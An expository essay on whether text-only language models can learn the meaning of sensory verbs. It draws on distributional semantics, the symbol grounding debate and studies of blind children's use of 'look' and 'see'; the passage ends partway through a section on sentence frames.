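# Can text alone capture sensory meaning? Evidence from the verbs of blind and sighted speakers

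## The question, and how word meaning is measured in people and in text

Sensory words name things that people learn about mainly through one sense, such as colours, sounds, ways of looking and ways of giving off light. Most English speakers have seen water or broken glass sparkle, and those sights seem to give the word "sparkle" its meaning. But people who have been blind from birth also know and use the word. In a sense, so does a computer program whose only input is text, since it can produce acceptable sentences about sparkling lakes. What does "sparkle" mean to someone who has never seen light, and could it mean anything to the program?

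The philosophers John Locke and George Berkeley, writing in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, held that concepts come from the senses. On Locke's account, the mind has no ideas until experience supplies some, and it builds complicated ideas out of simple ones. Someone who lacks a sense therefore lacks the simple ideas it would have supplied. According to *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019), the British empiricists concluded that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts. Educational psychologists of the 1930s agreed, and dismissively called blind speakers' colour and light words "verbalisms".

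Ibn Tufayl, a twelfth-century Andalusian scholar, imagined the case differently in a story that opens *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012). A clever child, blind from birth, learns his whole city through his other senses and knows colours only from what people tell him. When he gains his sight and walks through the town, he finds that nothing contradicts what he believed. The story and the empiricists' argument are both thought experiments, and going further requires a way to measure what a word means to a person.

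### Meaning as a pattern of relations

Asking people for definitions is an imperfect way to measure word meaning, because people leave out whatever they think goes without saying. Bedny and colleagues point out that someone describing a zebra is more likely to mention its stripes than its mouth, though everybody knows that zebras have mouths. Two people can also define "peek" differently while knowing the same things about peeking.

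The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a way round this in 1970. They argued that people can say almost nothing useful about a mental representation on its own, but can report how it relates to others. For example, nearly everyone can report that orange is more like red than blue, even though hardly anyone can say what orange is like.

An experimenter can measure word meaning by collecting similarity ratings, such as how close "peek" is to "stare" on a scale from 1 (not at all similar) to 7 (very similar). The experimenter gets a rating for every pair of verbs on a list, so fifteen verbs need 105 ratings, and puts the ratings in a table with the verbs along both sides. This table, called a similarity matrix, records how close the verbs are to each other but doesn't describe any of them. Researchers can compare any two matrices for the same verbs, whether a blind speaker,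 a sighted speaker or a computer produced them.

Bedny and colleagues give some reasons to think that similarity ratings are informative. The ratings predict which words people confuse in memory. They change early in Alzheimer's disease, and the degree of disruption predicts how fast a patient declines over the next year. American students and Itzaj Maya adults agree substantially, but not entirely, about which mammals are alike. If ratings can reflect differences like these, then a match between blind and sighted speakers would be informative too. However, ratings of how similar animals are may reveal nothing about what people know of the animals' diets unless the experimenter asks about diets. Ratings are also only one of the things that psychologists call similarity. *Respects for Similarity* separates direct judgments from the similarity that researchers infer from behaviour, such as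 how often people mistake one thing for another, and from similarity as a theoretical construct.

### Vectors from text

The computer's version of the table comes from an idea in linguistics called the distributional hypothesis. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the other words it occurs with and their positions. He argued that words that differ more in meaning also differ more in distribution. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly all the same sentences, apart from odd ones that explain that the first is a fancier name for the second. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some sentences. Harris mentions in a footnote that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to him, did not think one could establish such a link between meaning and distribution.

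A distributional model turns the hypothesis into a procedure. The simplest kind counts how often each word in a large body of text occurs within a window of, say, four words on either side of each other word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia, where "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" occurs near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. The counts for a word form its vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as a direction in space. These vectors are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros, so researchers prefer shorter ones, often of 300 numbers, called word embeddings.

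Two methods for building word vectors are relevant here. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the first, word2vec, which was developed at Google. One version predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram is usually trained with a shortcut that *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added some months later.

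Skip-gram starts by giving every word random numbers, in fact two sets of them, one for when the word is the target and one for when it is a neighbour. Then it goes through the text. At "a tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes the pair apricot–jam as a true example and draws a few random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", to make false ones. For each pair it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, c·w, and a standard formula turns it into a probability that the words are neighbours:

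P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

Training adjusts the numbers so that P rises for "jam" and falls for "Tolstoy" and "matrix". The size of the adjustment depends on the error, so if P for "jam" is already close to 1, almost nothing changes. After training, the researchers keep only the vectors. "Glance" and "peek" may never occur in the same sentence, but if both often occur near "quickly" and "window", training moves their vectors towards the same places, and they end up close to each other.

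The other method, GloVe, starts by counting how often words occur near each other. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) motivate it with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about twelve times as likely to occur near "steam". For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio is close to 1. GloVe then looks for vectors whose dot products, plus a correction for each word, come as close as possible to the logarithm of the counts, with less weight on rare pairs. The example is relevant here because people find out that ice is solid by touching it, and the ratio between word counts reflects the same fact.

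Which words are close in such a space depends partly on the size of the window. A narrow window favours words of the same kind, while a wide one favours words from the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools when the window covers two words on each side, and "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it covers five.

### Three verbs, worked through

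A similarity matrix is usually computed from word vectors with cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Without the division, frequent words would look similar to everything because their vectors are longer. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The cosine of two embeddings can be as low as −1 because embeddings contain negative numbers.

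Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose that a tiny corpus gives these counts for three verbs of looking:

| | "briefly" | "for hours" | "secretly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| glance | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| peek | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| stare | 0 | 8 | 1 |

For "glance" and "peek" the dot product is 8×6 + 0×0 + 1×5 = 53. The lengths are √65 and √61, or about 8.06 and 7.81, and 53 divided by their product is 0.84. The other pairs work the same way. The last column holds the average ratings of some equally invented people:

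| Pair | Cosine | Human rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| glance–peek | 0.84 | 5.6 |
| peek–stare | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| glance–stare | 0.02 | 2.1 |

The scales are unrelated, so subtracting 0.08 from 2.7 would be meaningless. Rank correlation, or rho, compares only the order of the pairs. It is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's places in the two orderings. (Ties need a slightly different calculation.) In the table, both columns put the pairs in the same order, so every d is zero and rho is 1. If the raters had put glance–stare above peek–stare, two of the pairs would each be one place out, and rho would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of pairs because, with three, a random ordering gives a perfect score one time in six.

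The toy corpus contains nothing about light or eyes. Its verbs are distinguishable by how long the looking lasts and whether it is furtive, both of which English speakers put into words.

### The human ceiling

A model cannot be expected to reach a perfect rho, because people do not agree perfectly with each other either. The human ceiling is the agreement between two independent groups of people, and it is the most that a model can reasonably be expected to reach. Published figures often use a rougher substitute that compares individual raters, and the result depends on how they are compared. *SimLex-999* (2014), a standard test of 999 word pairs, correlated every rater with every other and got an average of 0.67. *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) lists a second figure for the same test, 0.78, which comes from comparing each rater with the average of all the others. This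 figure is higher because averaging cancels out individual quirks. It is also the fairer comparison, since a model has to match average ratings, and *Introducing two Vietnamese Datasets for Evaluating Semantic Models of (Dis-)Similarity and Relatedness* (2018), which presents a similar test for Vietnamese, prefers it for that reason. When models are compared with the average agreement between pairs of raters, they can seem to beat people. On the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999, the best system of the time scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the average pair of raters.

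To make a harder test, Gerz and colleagues had 843 people rate 3,500 pairs of verbs. Agreement was 0.84 between individual raters and 0.86 between each rater and the rest. Agreement with the human ratings was 0.36 for the best vectors made from text alone, and up to 0.63 for systems that also used hand-built dictionaries or collections of paraphrases.

Part of this gap comes from what the raters had to do. Gerz and colleagues told them to give opposites low scores, and "stay" and "leave" got 0.17 out of 10, though the two verbs presumably appear near many of the same words in text. Raters also had to separate similarity (a cup and a mug) from mere relatedness (a cup and coffee), and embeddings match ratings of relatedness better. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that the 2014 GloVe vectors correlate at 0.74 with people's ratings of relatedness in a test called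 MEN, but at only 0.37 with SimLex-999. When Carlson and colleagues retrained GloVe on a newer and larger corpus of 220 billion words and punctuation marks, much of it web pages and Reddit posts, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.27. The old and new corpora differ in kind as well as size, so this is not a clean test of quantity, but it suggests that the shortfall is not simply due to a lack of data.

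Word2vec and GloVe are old, and large language models do far more with text. The older models are still useful for this subject because it is clear that they learn only from which words occur near each other.

### Three questions in one

With these tools, the puzzle about "sparkle" splits into three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

If a model's matrix of cosines between visual verbs agrees with people's ratings almost as well as the human ceiling allows, then the relations that people report are present in text. A low score proves much less, since another method might find relations that this one missed.

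Do people learn this information from text, or from language more generally? Text could contain it without any blind person having learned it there. Someone who has never seen a crow can work out that it has feathers from the fact that it is a bird. This inference from kind does not require keeping track of which words occur together. Since either inference from kind or tracking word co-occurrence could produce a high rho, distinguishing them requires cases where they lead to different answers.

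People disagree about whether having the information amounts to knowing the meaning, partly because they disagree about what "meaning" is. Sahlgren (2008) argues that, on the assumptions of the distributional approach, vectors of this kind are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. Harris was more cautious. He thought the contexts in which words occur could be used to measure roughly how far two words differ in meaning, but not to define a word fully. Others, including the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, hold that a system with only words to go on lacks grounding, a connection between a word and what it is about that does not run only through other words. Even a rho of 1 would not persuade them, because they can grant that all the relations match and still ask what the words are about. Evidence from blind speakers challenges one version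 of this view. If a person can know what "sparkle" means without ever having seen light, then never having seen light is not enough to explain why a program does not know it.

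## The argument that text alone cannot give sensory meaning

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is not specific to sight. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads to more characters the learner can't read. He thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already spoke another language, much as people decipher ancient scripts by drawing on a language they know and their knowledge of the world. But he thought nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as someone trying to do so. He called this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything except more symbols.

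Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the same thought to language models. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place. It manages small talk well. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends vague praise that was well received before. Later, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered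 "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker wants to get across or get done by using it. Understanding is getting from e to i. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Put together with Harnad's dictionary, the argument goes like this:

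1. The meaning of a word is a relation between the word and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text gets words and their order, and nothing else.
3. Words and their order are not enough to work out how words relate to anything outside language.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

If the third premise is true, more text doesn't help, and Bender and Koller let the octopus listen for as long as it likes.

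Unlike Harnad's argument, the British empiricists' argument about blind people assumes that a person can learn what "sparkle" means only by seeing something sparkle. Blind speakers directly test that assumption. In Harnad's theory, only a few elementary words need a direct connection to the senses, and other words can inherit theirs from them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise a zebra at first sight. His theory therefore does not rule out a blind person learning "sparkle" through words they learned by touch or hearing. On his account, a text-only model cannot learn meanings this way because none of its words are connected directly to the senses.

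The octopus story includes a prediction that has not held up, since language models now give sensible answers to questions about catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore retell the story with an octopus whose deception the islanders might never detect. This leaves the philosophical question of whether such an octopus would mean anything by its messages. Current chatbots are not a clean counterexample to the third premise, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. Bender and Koller exempted systems that get extra information of this sort. Still, it is hard to believe that the models learned about catapults mainly from people's ratings.

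### Three things that "sensory meaning" could be

Knowing the word "sparkle" includes knowing how it relates to other words. A sparkle is brighter than a glimmer and less steady than a glow, and lakes and diamonds sparkle more often than carpets do. Bender and Koller don't deny that models pick up such relations, but they call similarity of meaning a weak reflection of actual meaning. The argument above applies to these relations only in that its first premise doesn't count them as meaning.

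Someone who knows what a verb means might also be expected to pick out what it describes. If they see two lakes and one is sparkling, they should be able to tell which. The octopus can't do this with coconuts, and this ability is the main target of the argument. Harnad separates discriminating, which is judging how alike two things are, from identifying, which is saying what a thing is, and notes that people can discriminate between things without knowing what they are. He is writing about objects, but the distinction also applies to similarity ratings of words, which are relative judgments. A speaker could rate "glow" and "shine" as very similar without being able to identify either.

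However, a speaker can talk about something without being able to identify it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. This person's word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people in the community can tell the trees apart. In the same way, a blind person who says that the lake is sparkling is talking about sparkling, even if someone else has to check. So even if a system can't identify sparkling things, its word "sparkle" may still refer to them.

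The argument hardly addresses what it is like to see something sparkle. Harnad admits that a system could pass every test he proposes and still lack subjective meaning. If knowing "sparkle" required having had the visual experience, then by definition blind people would not know the word, and asking them to rate anything would be pointless.

A weaker version of the idea is that understanding a word involves reactivating traces of sensory experience. Some evidence suggests that sighted people do this. After reading that someone hammered a nail into a wall, they are quicker to recognise a picture of a horizontal nail than a vertical one, although the sentence doesn't mention the nail's direction. But Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) explain in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* that most of this evidence can't settle whether the sensory activity helps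 people understand the sentence or merely follows from understanding it. Unless it helps, its absence is no reason to doubt that blind people, or models, understand.

### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

Bender and Koller also applied their argument to programming languages. They argued that a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program outputs, should have no way to learn how to run a program. Others pointed out that code contains tests, which state what a piece of code should return and so connect programs to their results within the text. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to use the tests already has partial grounding.

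Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such statements could take an ideal learner. Their learner may choose any two expressions and any context, and ask whether the two have the same value there. This is generous, since a real model gets only the assertions that people happened to write. The learner emulates the language if it can build a representation μ(e) of each expression e such that, in every context k where both expressions make sense,

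value(e, k) = value(e′, k) if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), k) = yes

Here δ is a procedure that compares two finished representations without asking any more questions.

The learner can always do this if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. It lists all possible strings of symbols, shortest first. To represent "2+6", it asks whether each string in turn equals "2+6". The first match is "8", and the learner records its position in the list. "5+3" leads to the same position, so the learner can tell that the two sums are equal. This would be extremely slow, but the search always finishes because every expression equals itself.

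When values depend on context, emulation can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of small programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M. In each language, one program prints whether n is less than M, and another prints "True". The learner has to find out for which n the two outputs agree. Suppose it tries values of n up to 1,000 and the outputs always agree. M could be infinite, in which case they agree for every n, but M could also be 1,001, and all the answers so far would have been the same. The learner ends up with the same representations in both cases, so in one of them it must be wrong about some n above 1,000. The same problem arises however many values it tries, because M could always be just above the largest.

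I would not conclude much about ordinary language from this. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. The impossibility depends on n having no upper limit. With a limit of a million, the learner could find M in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range. The definition also allows no mistakes in any context, a standard that human speakers don't meet. Later experiments did find that context matters in practice. According to *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), language models trained on expressions from a simple logical language learned to work out the expressions' values when those values didn't depend on context, but did much worse when they depended on it.

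The positive result bears more directly on "sparkle". Even when the ideal learner succeeds completely, it knows only which expressions have equal values. It has a position in a list for "8", but nothing connects that position to eight of anything. In this model, text can give a learner at most perfect knowledge of relations between expressions.

### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers and psychologists think that the meaning of a concept consists mostly in its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. Someone who knew all of those relations would then know nearly all of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. "Justice" and "wit" mean something though there is no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion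 although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It would still be a stamp, roughly because someone pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. Knowing such relations lets a person work out which things are stamps. On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter", "pay" and "deliver" go together has learned part of the meaning.

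This reply is strong for "stamp". It is weaker for sensory words, because a glass stamp is still a stamp, but a sparkle that doesn't look like anything is hard to make sense of. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this difference by treating reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters more for some concepts than others. They also agree that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what it looks like. Their disagreement with Bender and Koller over "sparkle" is then mostly about whether partial knowledge counts as "meaning".

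The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argue that text alone leaves out too much to give words their sensory meaning. As Xie and Alanwar summarise their view, distributional models come close to people's judgments of word similarity but lack the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. People usually say that a lake is sparkling because they have looked at it, and perhaps because they want someone else to come and look, but a matrix of word similarities contains neither the perception nor the goal. Piantadosi and Hill accept that these gaps are real but consider them matters of degree. For example, people knew something about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O, and the discovery made their concept richer.

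Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words need a connection to the world and argue that text can provide one. They think sensory input is irrelevant, because linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog connects one internal state to another without explaining why the picture is about dogs. To explain what makes an internal state about something, they borrow two conditions that theories of mental representation usually use. The state must carry information about the thing, and it must have the function of doing so. Functions come from a history of selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept past animals alive.

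They argue that a language model can meet both conditions. It gets its information indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, but most people also know about enriched uranium only indirectly, and their statements are still about uranium. Selection happens in training, when developers adjust a model to answer more accurately and so keep the internal states that help it do this. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text might sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict the next move in a board game can develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, because this helps it predict.

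If this is correct, a text-only model's "sparkle" could be about sparkling without the model being able to recognise a sparkle, much like Putnam's speaker and the elm. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content does not imply understanding language or being conscious. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune those until their internal states lead to the right behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states are about temperature in a very thin sense. But that sense may be too thin to answer the question people had in mind when they asked whether a model knows what "sparkle" means. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their approach altogether and takes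 grounding to be something that living organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them.

The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned the broader assumption that thinking requires senses. He argues that a being without any senses could still think, and might do mathematics, for instance. His argument counts against the claim that a text-only model can't think because it can't sense, but it doesn't settle whether such a being could have the concept of a sparkle. Sensory words are the hardest case for his position, because their concepts are the ones a being without senses would be most likely to lack.

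According to Xie and Alanwar, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks that objections about missing grounding are premature until researchers have worked out what text-only models' internal representations are like. On this view, grounding matters because of how it affects a mind's representations. If such a model turned out to have representations with the same structure, it would be odd to object that it had learned only from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

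### Swapping bright and dim

Pavlick's proposal makes it important to know which structures could settle the matter, and similarity alone can't. Suppose verbs for giving off light differed only in brightness, and four of them had the invented values below. A second speaker has the scale reversed, so each of their values is 8 minus the first speaker's.

| | Brightness | Brightness, backwards |
|---|---|---|
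| glimmer | 1 | 7 |
| glow | 2 | 6 |
| shine | 4 | 4 |
| blaze | 7 | 1 |

Let the similarity of two verbs be 7 minus the size of the difference between their values. Both speakers then give "glimmer" and "glow" a 6, "glimmer" and "blaze" a 1, and "glow" and "shine" a 5. All six pairs match because one speaker's values are 8 minus the other's, and (8 − a) − (8 − b) = b − a, so each difference changes sign but not size. The speakers' rho is 1, although one of them thinks that a blaze is the faintest kind of light.

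Word embeddings have the same problem. Changing the sign of the third number in every vector, for example, leaves all the cosines the same, since (−a)(−b) = ab. The skip-gram training formula also depends only on the dot products of target and neighbour vectors. Changing the sign in both sets therefore leaves every probability the same, and both versions fit the training text equally well. Even if the third number tracked brightness, its sign would not show which end was bright.

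This also limits what similarity ratings can show about people. If a blind speaker had swapped the meanings of "bright" and "dim", comparing similarity matrices would not reveal it. It would be surprising if anyone had, but the evidence that they haven't comes from what blind people say about blazes and glimmers, not from how similar they rate the two words.

Adding more words rules out small swaps but allows larger ones. "Blaze" goes with "blinding", and "glimmer" goes with "faint". If the second speaker swapped only the verbs, "blaze" would end up close to "faint" and the matrix would change. If the speaker also swapped "blinding" and "faint", the matrix would match again. The same happens with "dark", "night" and "sunglasses". This resembles Harnad's dictionary, and in one sense the ambiguity has only moved to a larger set of words.

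Even so, the larger swaps are harder to believe, because bright and dim are not mirror images. Darkness is a lower limit, but brightness has no obvious upper limit. Very strong light hurts, people squint at the sun, and most people sleep at night. Someone who read "blaze" as the faintest light would also have to reinterpret "hurt", "squint" and "sleep", and would soon find no reading that made most sentences in a large body of text true. The four verbs show this on a small scale, since "glimmer" and "glow" are close together and "blaze" is far from both. Suppose four lamps had brightness 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the verbs were spaced the same way. A person with a light meter could match the verbs to the lamps from the distances alone, because only one matching fits. If the verbs and lamps were at 1, 3, 5 and 7, the reversed matching would fit equally well.

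The pattern of words in text may well contain enough to rule out the swap, but using it requires something to compare it with, such as the lamps that the person with the light meter has. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has proposed making such a comparison by lining up a language model's word vectors with the vectors that a computer vision model assigns to images. Eichholtz (2023), in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, disputes that this would give the words reference. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, compare text-only models with vision models by counting how many nearest neighbours an item has in common in the two systems. This measure needs the same caution, because a model that had brightness consistently reversed would get the same score.

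However, the missing information could be very small. The LessWrong post *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is useless on its own, but a very brief key to the language would turn it into a description of the whole world, even though the key contains far less information than the encyclopaedia. For a scale such as brightness, a single example might be enough, since pointing at a fire and saying "that's a blaze" would rule out the backwards reading. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments by Roma Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples to line up their own structure with a structure in the world. Bender and Koller could therefore be right that text lacks the key, even if Piantadosi and Hill are right that it supplies nearly everything else.

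### Text that sighted people wrote

Sighted people write most text. When they write that the stars were glimmering or that the headlights were blinding, they record something about what they saw. The GloVe ratios for "ice" and "steam" come from the same kind of record. A text-only model has never seen anything, but its training data depends on what people have seen.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's central argument is that text carries the world's imprint, as they put it, because its writers live in the world. On their account, the model is one more link in a chain of testimony, like someone who learns about ancient cities from books. Harnad's argument suggests the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If the model's words have meaning only because the writers' words did, then the meaning is borrowed. A book can also contain a lot of information about sparkling without understanding the word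 "sparkle".

Bender and Koller describe the messages in the cable as a projection of what the islanders want to communicate, and think that recovering the original is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill also describe text as a projection, of how people use concepts, but they think a learner can recover part of the original. They point out that physicists can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions by following a single measurement over time, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. These examples are encouraging, but a reconstructed geometry is still a set of relations, and someone who knew only the numbers would not know that they were about the moon.

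Xie and Alanwar take a position in between. They hold that text contains the relations among words, while the content comes from each reader's own senses, so a model without senses has to infer the content from neighbouring words. They compare this to how people born blind learn what animals look like. The comparison is good as long as it isn't taken to mean that sight played no part, since blind people, too, learned visual words from mostly sighted speakers. If everybody had always been blind, English would probably not have the word "sparkle" in its present sense.

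### What blind speakers could prove

If blind adults know the same things about visual verbs as sighted adults, the claim that a learner needs sight to know these verbs would be false. A single blind person with this knowledge would be enough to refute it.

Even if blind people understood visual verbs as sighted people do, that would not show that text is enough. Showing that would require a learner with only text, and blind people also have touch, hearing and bodies, and they talk to people who answer. Bender and Koller rely on conversation more than on vision in their argument. They cite a study in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. A blind child can ask what "sparkle" means and get an answer,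 which the octopus could not do while it was only listening, even if neither has seen a lake sparkle.

A blind adult's knowledge is therefore compatible with Harnad's argument, which requires only that some words connect to the world by some route. But if a blind person can learn from others that glimpses are short and blazes are bright, then language can carry information about how things look. This makes it less plausible that blind speakers are as badly placed as the octopus to learn about looks. Whether a learner with no other contact with the world could pick up this information depends on the learner. If a text-only model passed the same tests, that would show that text written by sighted people is sufficient for whatever the tests measure.

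## A blind child's understanding of "look" and "see", and adults' definitions

Many blind children start saying "look" and "see" at about two and a half, often as early as sighted children. In 1932, the educational psychologist Thomas Cutsforth called such words empty "verbalisms", a criticism that lasted for decades. According to *Verbal definitions of familiar objects in blind children* (2012), two authors argued in 1965 that blindness deprives people of information they need to build a rational picture of the world, and a 1980 study reported more verbalism in blind children than in sighted ones. Other researchers disputed that blind people's language is defective.

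Listening to blind children talk can't show whether they understand "look" and "see", because a child could say "I see the dog" without understanding it. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus also produces good sentences without understanding them. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman therefore gave a blind child instructions and watched what she did.

Landau had to argue for the project. Gleitman had studied deaf children who could see the world but had little access to the language around them, and Landau pointed out that blind children have the reverse problem. In *Interview with Lila Gleitman* (Gomes and de Carvalho, 2018), Gleitman recalled first replying that they could study people with broken arms next. She also expected to find many deficits.

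### What Kelli did

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, summarised work that their book *Language and Experience* covered in full a year later. They followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years. Their most detailed tests of "look" and "see" compared one blind three-year-old, whom later papers call Kelli or Kelly, with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

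When an experimenter told them to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while Kelli kept her head still and moved her hands all over its surface. She clearly gave "look" a meaning different from that of "touch". She could also follow the instruction to touch the table but not look at it, which a child who thought the two verbs meant the same would have found contradictory. She banged on the table, and when told that she could now look, she explored all of it.

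The blindfolded children tested whether any three-year-old who can't see would start feeling around. They didn't, even when the experimenter told them to look with their hands. They turned their eyes to the table and did something pointless with their hands, such as putting their palms together as if praying. Landau and Gleitman concluded that, for all the children, "touch" meant "make contact" and "look" meant something like "explore with the sense you mainly use to find out about objects".

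Kelli's responses to her mother suggest that she didn't think "look" only meant "feel thoroughly", because she didn't expect her mother to look with her hands. When Kelli heard "Let mommy touch", she put the object in her mother's hand, but for "Let mommy see" she usually held it up at a distance. When asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, she turned the right way round, whichever way she had been facing. When asked to make it so that her mother couldn't see an object, she put her body in between. Bedny and colleagues describe another occasion when she hid the object in her pocket. If she had thought that seeing was a kind of touching, she could have just moved the object out of reach.

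Kelli understood "see" one way for herself and another way for sighted people, and she knew how distance, direction and obstacles affect whether sighted people can see something. The tests provide much less evidence about what she thought people find out by seeing, and they involved only one child.

Colour words show more clearly what blind children's understanding lacks. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings* (Gleitman, 1990) reports that sighted four- and five-year-olds apply colour words to the colours they see, while blind children of that age ask for help. One blind child explained that flowers in the woods are pink "because we name them pink". Yet blind children knew what sort of thing can have a colour. They accepted that a cow might be green, but said an idea could not be, because "it's only in your head". They also didn't mistake colours for sizes, although they could feel size.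 Kelli, who was blind, knew that sighted people could perceive colours and that she couldn't. The children therefore had the right category for colour words without knowing which property of objects the words pick out.

Gleitman takes Locke's theory to imply that blind people can learn "statue" and "sweet" but not "see" or "red". Landau says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box* that Locke's idea hasn't held up. That seems right for "see". For "red" it is only half right at this age, since these children knew that red was a property of physical objects but couldn't tell what the property was.

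### Boots within reach

Landau and Gleitman first tried the obvious explanation, that Kelli learned "look" from the situations in which her mother said it. A mother will presumably say "Look at this boot" to a blind child only when the boot is near enough to feel. If she had rattled the boot by the child's ear each time, the child might have decided that "look" meant "listen".

Landau and Gleitman tested whether the child could have learned what "look" and "see" meant from how near objects were when her mother used the words. They used 15 hours of video of the mother and child, recorded before the child used these words freely. For each common verb, they calculated how often the object was within the child's reach when the mother used the verb. This was 72% of the time for "look", 39% for "see", 97% for "put" and "give", and 100% for "hold". If nearness alone had guided the child, she should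 have used "hold" and "put", rather than "see", for exploring by hand.

The cue did separate "give" from "get", since the mother used "get" with an object in reach only half the time. It failed for "see" and "look" because of sentences like "Let's see if Granny's home", which the mother said while dialling the phone, and "You look like a kangaroo in those overalls". She wasn't telling the child to examine anything in either case. A child who doesn't yet know what the verbs mean can't exclude such sentences for that reason, but she might notice that they are built differently. When Landau and Gleitman kept only simple sentences such as "Look at this boot!" and "See? This is a pumpkin", the object was within reach every time for "look" and 72% of the time for "see". The figure for "see" rests on just seven sentences, five of them with the object in reach.

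### Sentence frames

The pattern of phrases around a verb is its sentence frame. English verbs differ in the frames they allow:

| Frame | look | see | give |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ at the boot | yes | no | no |
| I ___ that Granny is home | no | yes | no |
| ___ what Barbara brought | yes | yes | no |
| ___ the book to Mary | no | no | yes |

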